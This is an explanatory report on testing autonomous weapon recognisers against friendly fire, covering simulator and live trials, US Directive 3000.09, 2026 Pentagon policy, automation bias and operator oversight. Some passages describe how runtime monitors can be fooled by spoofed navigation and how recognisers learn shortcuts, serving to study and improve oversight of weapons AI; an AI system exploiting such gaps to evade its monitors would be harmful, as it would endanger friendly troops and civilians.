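Testing the software on the robot's own computer exposes faults that come from the machine itself. Suppose the recogniser labels an image in 0.05 seconds on the developer's workstation but takes 0.4 seconds on the robot's small, hot computer. If a friendly vehicle and an enemy one pass each other, each driving at 10 metres per second, their relative position changes by 8 metres before the label arrives. If the software attaches the label to whatever is now in that part of the image, it can label the friendly vehicle "hostile".

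The scene still comes from the simulator, so a robot that mistakes friends under trees for enemies can pass. An ordinary screen also can't reproduce an engine's heat, and signals sent straight to the robot's computer bypass its lens and sensor.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) also lists surrogate platforms among its methods. A tester can install the robot's software on a cheaper or safer vehicle and drive it over real ground before the robot itself is ready. The results may not fully carry over if the finished robot's camera sits higher or shakes more than the surrogate's.

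### Live trials with an opposing team

For a live trial, the army disables the weapon, sends out real friendly vehicles with their crews, and asks another team to play the enemy. The robot has to cope with real mud, engine heat, radio faults and drivers who take wrong turns.

The opposing team can copy identification panels, jam position reports, or park a decoy beside a friendly patrol. It will look harder for weaknesses if it scores a point each time the robot aims at a friend. The tester should also include unexpected events, such as friendly crews getting lost, switching off their transponders or retreating towards the robot, because Patriot's errors were especially likely when events did not go as planned.

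Real vehicles are expensive, so the guidebook recommends live, virtual and constructive testing. Real people operate real vehicles in the live part and simulated vehicles in the virtual part, while a computer controls simulated people and vehicles in the constructive part. A test can then combine ten real tanks with 200 simulated ones, but only the real ones test the robot's camera.

A live trial can miss faults that involve the enemy's own equipment. If the opposing team drives the army's vehicles with plywood added to change their shape, a recogniser may pass the trial by spotting the plywood. The crews also know that nobody will shoot at them, so they may not behave as they would in an ambush. Few armies could stage the roughly 30,000 encounters with friendly forces needed to support a claim of fewer than 1 error in 10,000.

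### At the front with the weapon locked

An army can next send the robot out with its troops but not let it fire. The robot labels what it sees and records each time it would have fired. This tests it against the actual mix of friends and enemies, with the markings and tactics in use that month.

It can also produce many encounters. If 20 robots each meet 15 friendly vehicles a day, they will have 30,000 encounters in 100 days, although repeated meetings with the same trucks aren't independent trials.

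The army still has to find out which side each vehicle was on. Suppose the robots record 1,000 moments when they would have fired. Investigators establish that 900 of the targets were enemies and 20 were friends, but can't identify the other 80. Between 2% and 10% of the targets were then friends. The unidentified vehicles probably include many of the hardest cases, so leaving them out would make the robots look safer than they are.

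Testers also can't see what happens after a shot while the weapon is locked. Once a robot fires, smoke rises, vehicles scatter, and a friendly crew may drive towards it for cover. The enemy has little reason to study or deceive a robot that never fires, so some tricks will appear only after the army unlocks the weapon.

### Limits on area and target type

When the army does give the robot permission to fire, it can restrict that permission to an area, a period and certain kinds of target. If $N$ friendly vehicles enter the area during a mission and the robot attacks each with probability $e$, then

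$$\text{expected attacks on friends} = N \times e$$

With an error probability of 1% and 20 friendly vehicles in the area ($N = 20$), the robot attacks a friend about once in five missions. If the commander picks an area that friendly vehicles rarely enter, so that $N$ averages 0.2, the robot does so about once in 500 missions, even though its recogniser is no more accurate.

This depends on friendly units staying out of the robot's area. Scouts get lost, front lines move, and a jammed robot won't receive a warning that a friendly unit has entered. A permission that expires after 20 minutes limits the damage.

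The guidebook also lists runtime assurance, in which a separate program monitors the system while it operates and intervenes if the system breaks a limit. A program that only checks whether the robot is inside its permitted area can be simple enough to test thoroughly. But if false navigation signals shift the robot's reported position by two kilometres, the program will enforce the boundary in the wrong place.

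Restricting target types is less reliable because the robot must recognise the type. An order to attack only missiles wouldn't have saved the British Tornado, since Patriot's computer had classified it as a missile.

### Footage from a real war

Developers can also improve the recogniser with combat footage, which shows damaged vehicles, home-made cages and crews hiding from drones. OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected about 2 million hours by late 2024, according to its founder, Oleksandr Dmitriev.

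A developer can train the recogniser on part of the footage and test it on the rest. Testing on the most recent months is better than testing on a random selection, which can put nearly identical frames from the same video in both sets. Newer footage also shows whether the recogniser still works as vehicles and tactics change.

Labels from a battlefield are less certain than labels from a simulator. If a pilot attacks a friendly vehicle by mistake and nobody notices, the archive may contain a friendly vehicle labelled "hostile". If 5% of the labels in a test set are wrong, a recogniser that identifies every vehicle correctly scores 95%, while one that has learned to repeat the labellers' mistakes can score 100%.

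The way soldiers film can create a shortcut too. If most videos of enemy vehicles come from attack drones and most videos of friendly ones come from soldiers' phones, the recogniser can learn to tell the sides apart by the type of camera. All the footage also comes from one war, so a recogniser trained on Russian and Ukrainian vehicles in Ukraine is poorly prepared to tell a partner's vehicles from an enemy's in a desert.

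### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A type of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a robot ordered to attack any T-72 in a valley is autonomous, even though a person chose the valley and the type of tank.

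Designers must let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to decisions about force. A person has to judge the conditions in which the weapon will be used and choose to send it out, but after that it can act on its own, without anyone having to approve each shot (Congressional Research Service, 2026). US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026).

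The directive's testing requirements are fairly demanding in principle. They include realistic tests against adaptive adversaries and an analysis of unexpected behaviour. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intends. If it can't, it must break off the attack or ask an operator. The whole process must provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected and is robust enough to minimise failures. Scharre (2023) noted that the previous version used the stricter word "ensure".

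The directive sets no maximum error rate and no minimum number of trials, so one official might be sufficiently confident after 100 friendly encounters without an error, and another only after 30,000. It also defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", since a weapon that never fired would avoid all such failures but be useless.

After a software change, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. Automation makes frequent updates practical, but a change that makes the robot worse at recognising friends can go unnoticed if the simulator lacks the situations where recognising them matters.

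Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A substantial change in algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

Some weapons don't need this approval, including those that defend bases, crewed vehicles or ships from sudden attacks, as long as an operator supervises them and they target equipment rather than people. This exemption appears to cover many uses of air defences such as Patriot and Aegis, which have already attacked friendly aircraft. Exempt weapons must still go through testing.

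Britain's rules leave a similar amount to judgement. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on military AI calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) of June 5, President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year. The deadline passed on September 3, but no new version appears to have become public by early December. The memorandum also called for standard methods of testing military AI within 120 days and for plans for an AI test range.

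CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that carries the explosive. If officials adopted this definition, they could review a recogniser used in many kinds of drones as a weapon itself. Congress is also considering rules, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* says their final passage is uncertain.

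Under the directive, the Pentagon's operational test office must evaluate whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have met the testing standards. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader.

In October 2026, the congressional auditors who had once criticised the Aegis trials published a survey of ten officials, each working on a different military AI project. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, which is how an army would find faults that its trials had missed. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible-AI principles. The sample was small, ten of more than 300 projects,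 and some of those surveyed were at an early stage. The division that promotes the principles had filled three of the ten posts it was allowed.

The Pentagon also wants to field autonomous weapons faster. On September 30, Hegseth created Project Agincourt to prepare a new command for autonomous warfare. Its leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the military buys in larger numbers, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. Combat performance is realistic evidence, but a system can accumulate successful strikes quickly, and a rare attack on a friend may not occur until after the military has bought thousands. One task force is responsible for operational testing, training and deployment, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.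 Combining these jobs could speed up corrections, but it also gives testers a reason to avoid results that would delay their own deployment.

A separate memo on weapons that shoot down drones tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials will issue temporary approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk, and must use other services' existing test results to speed up decisions. Reusing results avoids needless retesting, but a test in one region may not have included the friendly drones that fly in another.

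### Should testers have a veto?

In *Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), defence analyst Branko Ruzic proposes teams that try to make a targeting system fail and can block it from being fielded. Currently, programme managers can accept such a team's findings and still field the system by declaring the risk acceptable. Ruzic would also require tests with allied, partner and captured vehicles, poor sensor data and broken communications. Contractors would have to document where their training data came from, and commanders would have clear authority to switch off a faulty system.

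A veto would give testers the power that Patriot's evaluators lacked when they reported training faults. It would work only if the testers included the right vehicles and resisted pressure to pass the weapon. Testing with coalition vehicles would also help reveal the errors that Shaya found for vehicle types with gaps in the reference images.

Ruzic's answer to the objection that testing takes too long is that a few weeks of it can prevent a friendly-fire incident that would halt operations for months. Whether this is right depends on how likely the incident is. Suppose testing takes six weeks, and an undetected fault would stop the army from using the robot for 26. Counting only lost time, testing pays if the chance that it prevents such a stoppage is above

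$$\frac{6}{26} \approx 23\%$$

If the tests catch only half of these faults, the chance of a fault has to be above 46% to justify testing. Counting the friends a faulty robot would kill lowers these figures, while counting the soldiers a working robot would have saved during the six weeks raises them. A short, focused set of tests is therefore much easier to defend in wartime than a long one.

### Human judgement and human error

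Ramos (2026) argues in *We Shot the Wrong People* that a person should make lethal decisions in close ground combat. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, 20 hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, snipers reported movement, and a machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

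Ramos thinks software might have prevented this by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but opposes letting it decide. A figure at a window may be hanging laundry or preparing to shoot. Ramos argues that soldiers can use context and behaviour to judge which, whereas software compares inputs with learned patterns, and that more data won't turn this into judgement.

His own case is awkward evidence for this, because an experienced leader with several sources of information still got it wrong. It better supports giving the leader a second opinion. Ramos also immediately told his commander that the decision had been his own, and a machine can't take responsibility in that way. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there are fewer objects to confuse, but the Tornado and the American jets that Patriot and the Gettysburg hit were all in the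 air.

Trabucco and Heller argue in *Beyond the Ban* that autonomous weapons should be judged against what soldiers actually do. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear impair soldiers' judgement. A gunner who expects enemies tends to notice the features that fit an enemy vehicle. In one experiment, people holding a gun were more likely to think that others were holding guns too. Trabucco and Heller conclude that autonomous weapons may eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers in some situations, and call for research to find out which.

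In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and infantry fighting vehicles lost, or 77%. That share is high partly because Iraqi forces destroyed so few. If they had destroyed another 100, the same 27 vehicles would have made up 20% of the losses.

Robots can also have weaknesses similar to human ones. Some researchers count a robot's lack of fear of death as an advantage, but a large penalty in training for losing the robot can make it shoot sooner, much as fear might. Training with many enemies can also make a robot expect them. To compare robots with soldiers fairly, a tester would give both the same encounters, with the same time and information, and count the friends they attack and the enemies they miss. The tester would also have to consider that many robots can make the same mistake on the same day.

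### How much an operator can catch

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it always leaves the final strike decision to an operator. Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center said this is meant to protect civilians, although his company also wants to reduce the operator's work. These are the companies' own accounts, so they don't establish how soldiers use the drones.

A human operator adds little if the only evidence is the image that misled the robot. A person looking at the same thermal image of a T-72 can't tell which side is using it either. The operator needs other information, such as a radio report that a friendly unit has just recovered a tank.

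People also check less carefully when a machine is usually right, a tendency called automation bias. Suppose a recogniser wrongly flags 100 friends as enemies in 10,000 encounters, and an alert operator catches 90 of these mistakes, so the robot attacks 10 friends. A better recogniser flags 20, but the operator has come to trust it and catches 8. The robot now attacks 12 friends, even though the recogniser makes a fifth as many mistakes. The Patriot crews who had learned to trust their system show this worry is realistic. Ruzic suggests exercises in which the software gives plausible but wrong advice, so operators practise overruling it.

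Careful checking is harder when requests arrive quickly. If one operator supervises 20 robots and each asks for approval every four minutes, five requests arrive per minute. At 30 seconds per check, the operator can handle only two a minute. After ten minutes, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one will wait about 15 minutes. To keep up, the operator would have to decide each request in 12 seconds.

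Human approval can also fail when the information about a target is wrong. On February 28, 2026, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, killing at least 168 people. The school had once been inside a neighbouring military compound. According to the Military Times report, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that the US military had used outdated intelligence that didn't show the school, and former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of that war. Many people share such work, but anyone who checks a target against the same outdated record will probably approve it.

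Some American planners expect the operator's role to shrink. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and Bloomberg reviewed it in a report carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine envisions systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it, and says the speed of future war may require complete autonomy. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. If the operator only monitors, however, they must step in to stop a shot, and a distracted operator may fail to do so.

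An enemy can cut the operator off from the robot by jamming the link between them. An army can program the robot to hold fire when it loses the link, but then the enemy can disarm it by jamming. If the robot may instead fire without approval, no one checks its targets during jamming, and a commander who discovers a fault can't switch it off. As a compromise, the operator could approve one particular vehicle as a target before the link fails, with the approval expiring within seconds or as soon as the robot loses sight of the vehicle. That could work against a tank on an open road, but it would be much less useful against incoming missiles, when there may be no time to ask for approval, or in a wood, where vehicles keep disappearing behind trees.
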